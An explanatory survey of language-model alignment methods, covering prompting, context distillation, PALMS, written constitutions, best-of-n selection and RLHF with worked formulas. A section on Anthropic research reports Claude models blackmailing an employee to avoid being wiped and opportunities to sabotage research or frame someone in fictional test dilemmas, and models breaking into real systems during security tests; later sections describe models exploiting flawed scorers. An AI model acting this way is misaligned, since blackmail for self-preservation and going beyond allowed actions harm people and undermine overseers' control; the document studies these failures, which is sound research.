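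The results for toxicity depended more on size. As the models grew, average toxicity rose steadily without the prompt but tended to fall with it. (Wang and colleagues later found almost no rise without the prompt, but they counted the openings that led to at least one toxic continuation instead of averaging the scores.) The prompt clearly reduced toxicity after harmless openings, but after toxic openings the large reduction appeared only at about 13 billion parameters. When Askell and colleagues looked at the worst of 25 continuations instead of the average, the prompt made smaller models more toxic after toxic openings and larger models less toxic.

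Some of this effect may come from a request to finish the sentence in a non-toxic way, which the prompted models received along with the 14 conversations. The base models received only the half-sentence. The researchers had to stop the prompted models from writing the person's next line, usually something like a cheerful thank-you, because those lines lowered the toxicity score by more than the prompt did.

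The prompt reduced ability on other tasks, a loss known as an alignment tax, but mainly in small models. Smaller models wrote fewer working Python functions with the prompt than without it, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote more. The test's wording may also have helped, since it had the assistant say that it had already tested the function and knew it was correct. Models of all sizes became slightly less accurate at guessing the last word of a passage.

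Nearly all the experiments on steering and tagging used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. If Askell and colleagues had kept to that limit, they would have had four models, the largest with 810 million parameters. The prompt made these models worse at programming, did little to reduce toxicity after toxic openings, and filled more than 80% of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once. It did lower toxicity after harmless openings, but other methods achieved larger reductions. Rejecting the prompt would have been reasonable on that evidence, but wrong for the models that mattered later. The small models were not good enough at using a long prompt. Askell and colleagues similarly concluded that interventions of this kind may be hard to evaluate on small models.

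People also compared the models in about 6,000 head-to-head trials. They preferred the prompted 52-billion-parameter model to the prompted 200-million one 84% of the time, but to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues attributed the narrow margin over the 13-billion model to hurried raters rather than to the models being equally good. A prompt with one conversation did almost as well as the full set of conversations, losing to it in 56% of comparisons at 13 billion parameters and 53% at 52 billion. The trials left out unprompted models because a base model would not have kept to the format of a conversation.

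The researchers did not expect prompting to be enough. A model that imitates a helpful assistant will also imitate the assistant's claims about itself, and may imply that it can book a flight when it can't. The researchers were more hopeful about learning from human preferences, which in the same paper did better than imitation when the answers could be ranked.

### Context distillation

A long prompt takes up space and computation in every conversation. Training the model on the prompt's text avoids this, but does not have the same effect as prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Training on the list, however long it lasts, does not make a model predict that its next text will begin with 64. The model learns that such lists are common, but still predicts that they start from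 the beginning. In the same way, training on the 14 conversations makes a model more likely to produce similar ones, whereas prompting with them makes it continue as if they had just taken place.

Context distillation trains for the second effect. Write $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for any other text, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the model under training. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

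$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_0(X \mid C),\; p_\theta(X)\bigr)$$

This is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions with the prompt and the new model's predictions without it. It reaches zero when the new model behaves exactly as the original did when prompted.

Suppose a user asks for advice on buying a knife. With the prompt, the original model begins its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6, with "What" with probability 0.1, and with some other word with probability 0.3. Without the prompt, the figures are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, because the model is inclined to add more questions. The divergence for this word is

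$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}$$

Training raises the new model's probability for "Sure" and lowers its probability for "What" until its probabilities match the prompted model's. The new model learns how probable each alternative should be, which is much more information than a single correct word would give it.

In practice, Askell and colleagues followed three steps:

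1. They put the prompt in front of passages from a mixture that was half ordinary training text and half Stack Exchange questions with answers.
2. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on the combined text and stored its probabilities for the 50 likeliest tokens at each position, with everything else grouped into a 51st category.
3. They trained models of every size to match those probabilities without seeing the prompt.

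The smaller models therefore learned from the largest model's prompted outputs rather than their own. This departs from the formula, so a small distilled model may have benefited from its teacher's size as well as from the prompt.

Distillation reduced toxicity about as much as the prompt did, and on the paired answers it did better than training on the prompt's text. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added a short prompt of two conversations after either kind of training. People preferred the prompted models to the distilled ones about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation worked slightly less well. But the distilled model needed no extra computation per conversation, and distillation could in principle use a prompt too long for the model to read during normal use.

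### Eighty answers about values

A few months earlier, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), both then at OpenAI, had tried to change GPT-3's behavior by training it on a very small set of written answers. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, they chose eight sensitive topics, such as health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. They then wrote 80 questions, 70 on broad subjects such as history and technology and 10 on topics where GPT-3 had done badly ("What makes a person beautiful?"). A professional writer wrote the answers, each 40 to 340 words long.

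The set therefore came to at most about 27,000 words. Solaiman and Dennison trained eight sizes of GPT-3 on it, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, going through the answers twice. This adjusted the largest model's weights only about 40 times. They also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia to see whether any well-written text would have the same effect.

The test had 40 new questions on the eight topics, and each model answered each question three times. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. Perspective API scored the same answers for toxicity. Models trained on the 80 answers received better ratings and were less toxic than the original models. The control models' toxicity was in between. The ratings rose with model size, and the largest models improved most.

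Abilities hardly changed. On 12 of 18 tests, such as arithmetic and word puzzles, the largest model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's, and it differed by no more than three on the rest.

Solaiman and Dennison also looked at the words the models most often used to describe groups of people. Training changed the largest model's top word for "White" from "Supremacy" to "Canadians". Other results were less reassuring. Training removed derogatory words for women but introduced "Tomboy", and it changed the largest model's top word for Muslims from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual".

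Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend when they trained models on clean web text, which reduced toxicity less in large models than in small ones. The tasks may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues gave their models half-sentences from the web, many of them toxic, and a better model of the web continues these more faithfully. The PALMS models only had to answer questions, in the format they were trained on. Solaiman and Dennison suggest that GPT-3's original training data already included plenty of text expressing the intended positions, and that the 80 answers mostly indicated which kind of text to draw on. A larger model has learned more from such text.

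Solaiman and Dennison also speculated that larger models would need fewer examples. But their comparison across sizes used the same 80 answers throughout, so it shows only that large models gained more from them. No one tried to provoke the models into contradicting the positions they were trained on. Solaiman and Dennison called the process relatively low-cost, while *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) objected that its reliance on people meant it took a lot of labor, time and money. Both descriptions are fair. Eighty answers cost very little compared with training GPT-3, but another culture's positions would require new writers and raters.

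### From a long prompt to written rules

The 2021 prompt's direct successor is the system prompt. Because training now teaches the model what an assistant is, the system prompt can simply state the job and its rules. Someone can also use it to give the model bad rules. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude 4 models had become more susceptible to harmful system prompts, and that the company's later training used more varied system prompts.

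Companies also train written rules into the weights. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety rules. Before answering, these models work out which rules apply and draft a reply that follows them. The first stage of training resembles context distillation. OpenAI puts the relevant rules in the prompt, has a model write out its reasoning and an answer, and then removes the rules before training on the result. This stage trains on finished text, whereas the 2021 method matched probabilities. In the second stage, according to BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, a judge model scores answers against the rules, and reinforcement learning raises the score. OpenAI later based GPT-5's safety training on the same method.

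Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have, and is more a description of character than a list of rules. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) put its length at 20,000 words, more than four times that of the 2021 prompt, and discuss its use in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

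### Training on the test, and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of teaching this material, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the models mainly with fictional dilemmas in which a model acts on its own with software tools. In one, the model learns from company emails that an employee who is having an affair is about to wipe it. Some models blackmailed the employee. In other scenarios, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

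The researchers think Claude 4 failed because nearly all its training in good behavior was ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar situation it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The first remedy tried was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior across the three kinds of scenario.

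| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, answers written under a special system prompt | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

The special system prompt told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed the prompt before training, as in context distillation. Answers written with and without the prompt both avoided the bad action, but those written with it more often explained why the action was wrong, which seems to account for most of the difference in results.

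Training on dilemmas like the test lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test but not on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose real training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. Developers who train this way can no longer rely on the test to warn them of misbehavior, and most of the danger remains.

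Training on the advice data gave better audit results with far less text, even though the data looked less like the test. In these conversations, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma, and the assistant helps them think it through. A model wrote each answer under a system prompt based on the constitution, then rewrote it after rereading the relevant section. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. So generating answers under a prompt and then removing the prompt is not enough by itself, and the quality of the answers matters a great deal.

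In the third approach, which used no demonstrations, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, before training it on ordinary chat. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The model learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. With a smaller, Haiku-class model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

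OpenAI had less success with a similar method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs, between pretraining and the final stages. The bad documents made the model behave worse on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The kind of document made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. The two companies used different documents, models and tests. Anthropic's documents also described one named character in detail, and Anthropic then trained the model to play that character, which may be why the effect lasted in Anthropic's model.

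Anthropic had used its methods in every production model since Opus 4.5 by the time *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more sober assessment. Lindsey, who studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Recent incidents support this. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the incidents to both operational failures and the models' willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, but that does not explain why they kept going.

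Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with Lindsey. They show that, in one company's tests on its own small and mid-sized models, the effects of some training data carry over much further than those of other data. It is still largely unknown how far the effects of the better data carry over in larger models, or in situations nobody has thought to test.

### Verdicts

Prompting survived, and system prompts are now used both to train and to run widely used models. Context distillation survived in changed form: OpenAI and Anthropic both generate answers under a prompt, then train on those answers with the prompt removed. No public document shows a developer using the original method, which matches a prompted model's probabilities on general text, for a widely used model in 2025 or 2026.

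The PALMS approach also survived in changed form. As in PALMS, Anthropic writes down the values it wants and trains on answers that express them. The dataset is still small by current standards, but models now write the answers, and the 3 million tokens of advice are dozens of times more text than the 80 answers used in 2021.

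## Sampling several answers and keeping the best

A model that writes its own training answers will write some bad ones, so developers need a way to pick out the good ones. The simplest is best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the best. It had already done well as a baseline. Ranking ten samples accounted for much of PPLM's control over sentiment, and best-of-n beat token-by-token steering when Mudgal and colleagues tested both for helpfulness. Researchers first used it to answer questions directly and only later to produce training data.

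### How far best-of-n moves a model

Best-of-n draws n independent answers to a prompt and returns the one that a scorer, usually a reward model, rates highest. In the first section's example, the three replies have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is the best. Best-of-4 returns the first reply only if all four samples are that reply, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. It returns the third reply if at least one sample is that reply, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34. It returns the second with the remaining probability, 0.53. With 16 samples, the third reply's probability rises to 0.81.

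Real answers are long enough that a model almost never writes the same one twice, which makes a general formula possible. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. For one random answer, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank $u$ by $n\,u^{n-1}$. With n at 16, the very best answers become 16 times as probable and a middling one becomes about 2,000 times less probable. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. For those answers, $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, so

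$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. For n = 64 it is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

This formula is only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though researchers often treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. However many samples the program draws, it can at most double the better answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n. In the example with three replies, best-of-16 gives a divergence of 1.62 nats, a little under the limit of 1.84. The formula is close to exact when every answer is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to include a repeat.

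Beirami and colleagues also showed that the best of n answers outscores a fresh answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The fresh answer is one of n + 1 independent draws, so it has at least a 1 in n + 1 chance of matching or beating all the others.

| Samples | Largest KL divergence (nats) | Largest win rate, by the scorer's own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
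| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

Once n is fairly large, the divergence is roughly ln n − 1, so each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. To match the 6 to 10 nats of Ziegler and colleagues' story experiments, best-of-n would need about 1,100 to 60,000 samples per answer. These figures overstate a little how many samples best-of-n needs to gain the same reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning has to move a model further than best-of-n does for the same gain.

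### Early results on large models

In two projects from 2021, OpenAI tested best-of-n on models with up to 175 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of the models in most early steering experiments.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 school arithmetic problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on written solutions. Then they had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, they sampled 100 solutions to each new problem and kept the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

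A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier of the same size solved slightly more problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. However, generating 100 solutions with the small model takes more than three times as much computation as generating one with the large model, even before the verifier scores them. The verifier did not help when there were few training problems.

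A large model generating solutions for a small verifier did much better than a small model paired with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suggest that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse signs of a good solution. Variety among the sampled solutions also mattered. As the researchers fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model for longer, its single answers improved, but after the first few passes over the data its 100 attempts became less likely to include a correct one.

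*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) tested best-of-n on answers that only people could judge, whereas a verifier for arithmetic learns from answers that a program can check. The researchers trained GPT-3 models to search the web and write paragraph-length answers with references, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum. The models first imitated about 6,000 human demonstrations. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between answers and used it for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

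People preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, people preferred its answers to those of the imitation-trained model only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time.

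Nakano and colleagues offered several explanations. Best-of-n uses much more computation per question, and with 64 attempts the model can visit many more websites and keep whichever search turned out well. The reward model had learned mainly from answers produced by imitation and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on text from the reinforcement-learning model. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, and it makes a model's answers less varied, which would explain why best-of-n helped less when combined with it.

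The first explanation matters most to anyone running a service. The trained model wrote one answer per question, while its competitor wrote 64. Nakano and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of computation per question, taking a moderate number of samples was worthwhile but taking a large number was not. The efficient choices were 4 samples with a 760-million-parameter model, 16 with 13 billion parameters and 64 with 175 billion. Larger models could therefore make better use of extra samples, but this required more computation for both the model and the sampling.

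### From answering users to making training data

Besides requiring more computation, best-of-n makes chat users wait. A chat service normally shows text as the model writes it, but best-of-n can't show anything until every candidate is finished. Mudgal and colleagues considered this delay intolerable for something as long as an essay. Their block-by-block version avoids most of the wait and reached the same reward with up to ten times fewer samples, but it still multiplies the computation for every user.

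Training the model on the best answers avoids having to sample many answers to every user's question. If a company wants the quality of best-of-30, choosing answers to a million training prompts takes 30 million samples. Using best-of-30 to answer 100 million questions a day would take 3 billion samples daily.

Developers usually call this method rejection sampling, although it compares answers with each other rather than accepting or rejecting each one separately. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the steps: choose prompts, generate several answers to each with the current model, rank them with a reward model, and fine-tune the starting model on the best. It adds that published recipes give little detail about which prompts to use or how to combine this stage with the other training stages.

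Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) is one of the more detailed accounts of this method. Meta trained successive versions of its chat model, and through the fourth version it used only rejection sampling to raise the model's scores from its reward models. After that, it also ran PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on each rejection-sampled model. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidates. The smaller models were trained on its highest-scoring answers, so they gained some of the larger model's ability as well as a tendency to produce what the reward models scored highly.

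Meta at first trained each version only on samples from the previous one, which made the third version worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which it says largely solved the problem.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process for models with up to 405 billion parameters. For each prompt, Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 answers from the latest chat model and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human comparisons. Meta fine-tuned on the chosen answers and other data, trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, and repeated the cycle six times. By the formula, choosing from 10 to 30 answers moves a model at most 1.4 to 2.4 nats, but each round starts from the previous round's improved model.

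Selection helps only if the scorer supplies information the model lacks. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the model's own programs, the training did not help and sometimes made it worse. The smaller Llama 3 models improved a lot when trained on programs from a stronger model. Meta therefore ran the largest model's code to check it. It generated about a million programming dialogues, returned error messages to the model when a solution failed, and kept only dialogues whose final code passed every check. The model got about a fifth of the solutions wrong at first and then corrected them.

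Meta tried a stricter filter on code examples for Llama 3. Earlier versions of the model graded the examples for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those with perfect marks. Test results fell, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of hard problems, so Meta revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. Plain best-of-n keeps one answer to every prompt, so it doesn't remove hard problems. But the best of 30 answers to a hard prompt may still be wrong, and the model then trains on a mistake.

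### Best-of-n distillation

Fine-tuning on winning answers is a crude way to make a model behave like its own best-of-n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, developed a more exact method at Google DeepMind. They started from the probability that best-of-n gives each answer. When repeats are rare, it is

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, q(y)^{\,n-1}$$

where $q(y)$ is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than $y$. This is the first section's formula for the wanted distribution, with $\log q(y)$ as the reward and β equal to 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore aims at the same kind of target as RLHF with a KL penalty, and a larger n corresponds to a weaker penalty.

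The reward depends only on an answer's rank, so the size of the winner's lead doesn't matter. It also punishes bad answers much more than it rewards excellent ones. Moving from the bottom 1% to the middle raises $\log q$ by 3.9, while moving from the middle to the top raises it by only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that these two features make a model less likely to exploit flaws in the reward model.

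BOND trains the model to match the best-of-n distribution in two ways at once. It imitates the winning answers, as Llama's recipe does, and it also has the model write its own answers and raises or lowers their probability according to rank. In a test on summarising news articles with n at 8, imitation alone produced lower-ranked answers, while an equal mixture of the two methods did about as well as the second alone and stayed closer to the best-of-n distribution overall.

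Sessa and colleagues also found a way to avoid drawing many more samples at once for each further nat. Applying best-of-2 to a model that already behaves like best-of-2 gives best-of-4. Another round gives best-of-8, and ten rounds in total give best-of-1,024, with only two answers compared at a time. This is exact only if the model learns to match best-of-2 perfectly in every round, which it won't in practice.

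Google used the method in Gemma 3, a widely distributed family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the reinforcement-learning stage was based on improved versions of BOND and two methods for averaging models. The rewards came from reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. Google credits the new recipe as a whole with large gains in mathematics, chat and following instructions, but the report doesn't state how much BOND contributed.

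Even the crude version, training on the best of n samples, appears to be competitive. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. Best-of-n training was among the top performers on summaries and on helpful, harmless dialogue, with an n of only 2 or 4. The judge model was only about 70% accurate, and each comparison used 200 prompts, so the order within the leading group means little.

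Distillation trains a model to give one good answer, but someone who still plans to sample many needs something slightly different. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on mathematics problems with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Training on the best of 16 samples improved the model's later best-of-n results, but reinforcement learning designed for that later selection improved them more.

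### Comparing a group of answers

Much current reinforcement learning starts the same way as best-of-n, with the model writing a group of answers to one question and a scorer rating them all. Methods such as GRPO then subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward, raise the probability of answers with a positive result, and lower the probability of the rest. The second part of BOND uses nearly the same subtraction.

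Suppose a model writes eight solutions to an equation and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The group method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward, so the correct solutions get +0.75 each and the wrong ones −0.25 each. The model learns from all eight, including what to avoid, whereas best-of-8 training would keep one correct solution and discard the other seven. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing under the group method, but best-of-8 with an imperfect reward model would still select one and train on it.

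In rejection sampling, a developer typically collects a large batch of answers from one version of the model before training the next, while reinforcement learning generates new answers after each small update. *Llama 2* describes this as a difference between breadth and depth, and notes that the difference shrinks when a developer repeats rejection sampling over many rounds.

### When the scorer is wrong

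Best-of-n returns the answer the scorer rates highest, even when that rating is wrong. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but has a feature that makes the scorer rate it above every good answer. Best-of-16 returns such an answer 1.6% of the time, best-of-64 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 63% of the time.

In experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, a 6-billion-parameter model solved more problems as the number of samples rose to 400, then fewer as it rose further, apparently because the search began to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. They could reduce this loss by taking a vote among several top-rated solutions to choose the final answer. With 3,200 samples, a vote among about the top 30 worked best.

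A better scorer puts off the decline, but improvement is slow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled the quality of answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that selection can raise average quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from, and $p$ is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the prompt. Even with unlimited comparisons, 16 samples can't add more than 1.9 standard deviations and 64 can't add more than 2.5. With few comparisons, the second term sets the limit, and drawing more samples can't raise it.

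They then tested scorers with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 8,192 samples per prompt, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. The best gain from each scorer grew roughly with the square root of $\ln M$, which rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons, $M$, increases 500-fold from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest scorer, $\ln M$ without the square root fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but returns from extra comparisons shrink rapidly under either one. The experiment can't detect flaws that the large reward model shares with the small ones.

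When developers use best-of-n to make training data, the model learns the scorer's mistakes. Meta checked for this with Llama 2 by also scoring its answers with a second, more general reward model, and saw no sign that the two models' scores were diverging. It had more trouble with style in Llama 3, whose early training data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies. Meta needed hand-written rules to remove or rebalance them, and doesn't say whether the reward model had favored them.

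### Verdict

Best-of-n survived in changed form. It was first used to choose an answer each time a user asked a question. In Gemma 3, its documented use is as a training target, and the trained model then answers in one attempt. Llama 3 used best-of-n at a much larger scale, but that recipe dates from 2024. The evidence that the method survived into 2025 therefore comes mainly from one family of fairly small models, and it would be stronger if the makers of the largest models described their training in as much detail as Meta once did.

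## Reinforcement learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning can use the same scorer as best-of-n, but it adjusts the model's weights a little after every batch instead of collecting good answers for the model to imitate later. In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. Their method combined human comparisons, a reward model, a KL penalty and the PPO algorithm. Later developers kept some of these parts and replaced others.

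### The 2019 method

In the style experiments, GPT-2 generated 24-token continuations of short book excerpts. Paid labellers saw four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive one. In early trials, people had struggled to give consistent scores on an absolute scale, and comparisons had been almost as useful.

The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number. If $x$ is the excerpt, $y_1, \dots, y_4$ are the continuations and $y_b$ is the labeller's choice, training reduces

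$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the four continuations 2, 1, 0 and 0. The formula gives a 61% probability that the labeller will pick the first. If the labeller does, the loss is 0.49. If the labeller picks the third, the loss is 2.49, and training raises the third continuation's score and lowers the others.

GPT-2 then trained on a reward with a KL penalty built in:

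$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward for a continuation that has become 20 times as probable as it was under the original model. Averaged over many continuations, the penalty is β times the KL divergence from the original model. It keeps the model's output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the writing coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

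Training runs with the same β could end up at quite different divergences, so in the style tasks a program adjusted β during training. If the divergence was at least 20% above its target, the program raised β by 2% at each step. Researchers still use this method, for example in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026).

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm that changes the weights. The model writes a batch of continuations, and a value function predicts how much reward each unfinished text will eventually earn. Roughly speaking, a token's advantage, $A$, measures how much better the text turned out than the value function predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, but it limits each step. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, PPO maximises

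$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

When ε is 0.2, a common setting, making a good token more than 20% more probable in one step brings no further gain. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so small steps can add up to a large change. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, trained on two million continuations.

Labellers preferred the model trained on only 5,000 comparisons to the original on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. Labellers also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time to one trained to score well on a classifier of Amazon reviews. A few thousand human choices were therefore a better guide than a ready-made classifier, even for a property as simple as cheerfulness. However, a model from this project later lost to PPLM in a small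 test.

### Smart copiers

After training on 60,000 human choices, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. These figures are suspiciously high for a 2019 model, and it was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries.

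Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers" because they had learned to skip greetings and other preambles and copy later text. Even so, labellers slightly preferred to them a program that always copied the first three sentences.

Copying kept most of the summaries accurate. The researchers found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries contained only claims the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But accuracy doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying. A labeller in a hurry can check a copied sentence at a glance, but has to read the post to check a paraphrase.

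Quality control was also difficult because Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons continuously while the model trained. By the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 46% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Reinforcement learning worked as intended, but the reward model had learned the labellers' preferences rather than the researchers'.

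### Better labels and larger models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the basic method but changed how the researchers worked with labellers. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. Labellers now agreed with the researchers on 77% of choices between two summaries, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

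The models were also larger, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached about 65% after an adjustment for its longer summaries.

The reward model was also worse than people at recognising when a shorter summary was better. When a labeller improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. In a separate experiment with an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues varied the KL penalty. As the summarisation model moved further from its starting point, people liked its summaries more at first and then less, until higher predicted scores corresponded to worse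 summaries.

The method also required a lot of compute and labour. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labellers' time. Doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model only 1.1 percentage points more accurate, while doubling the model's size added 1.8 points.

### InstructGPT

Summarising Reddit posts is a narrow task. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method for nearly anything OpenAI's customers might ask of GPT-3. They trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters in three stages:

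1. GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Nine ranked answers contain 36 comparisons, so one reading of a prompt yields a lot of data.
3. PPO trained the imitating model to score well on 31,000 further prompts, with a KL penalty for moving away from it.

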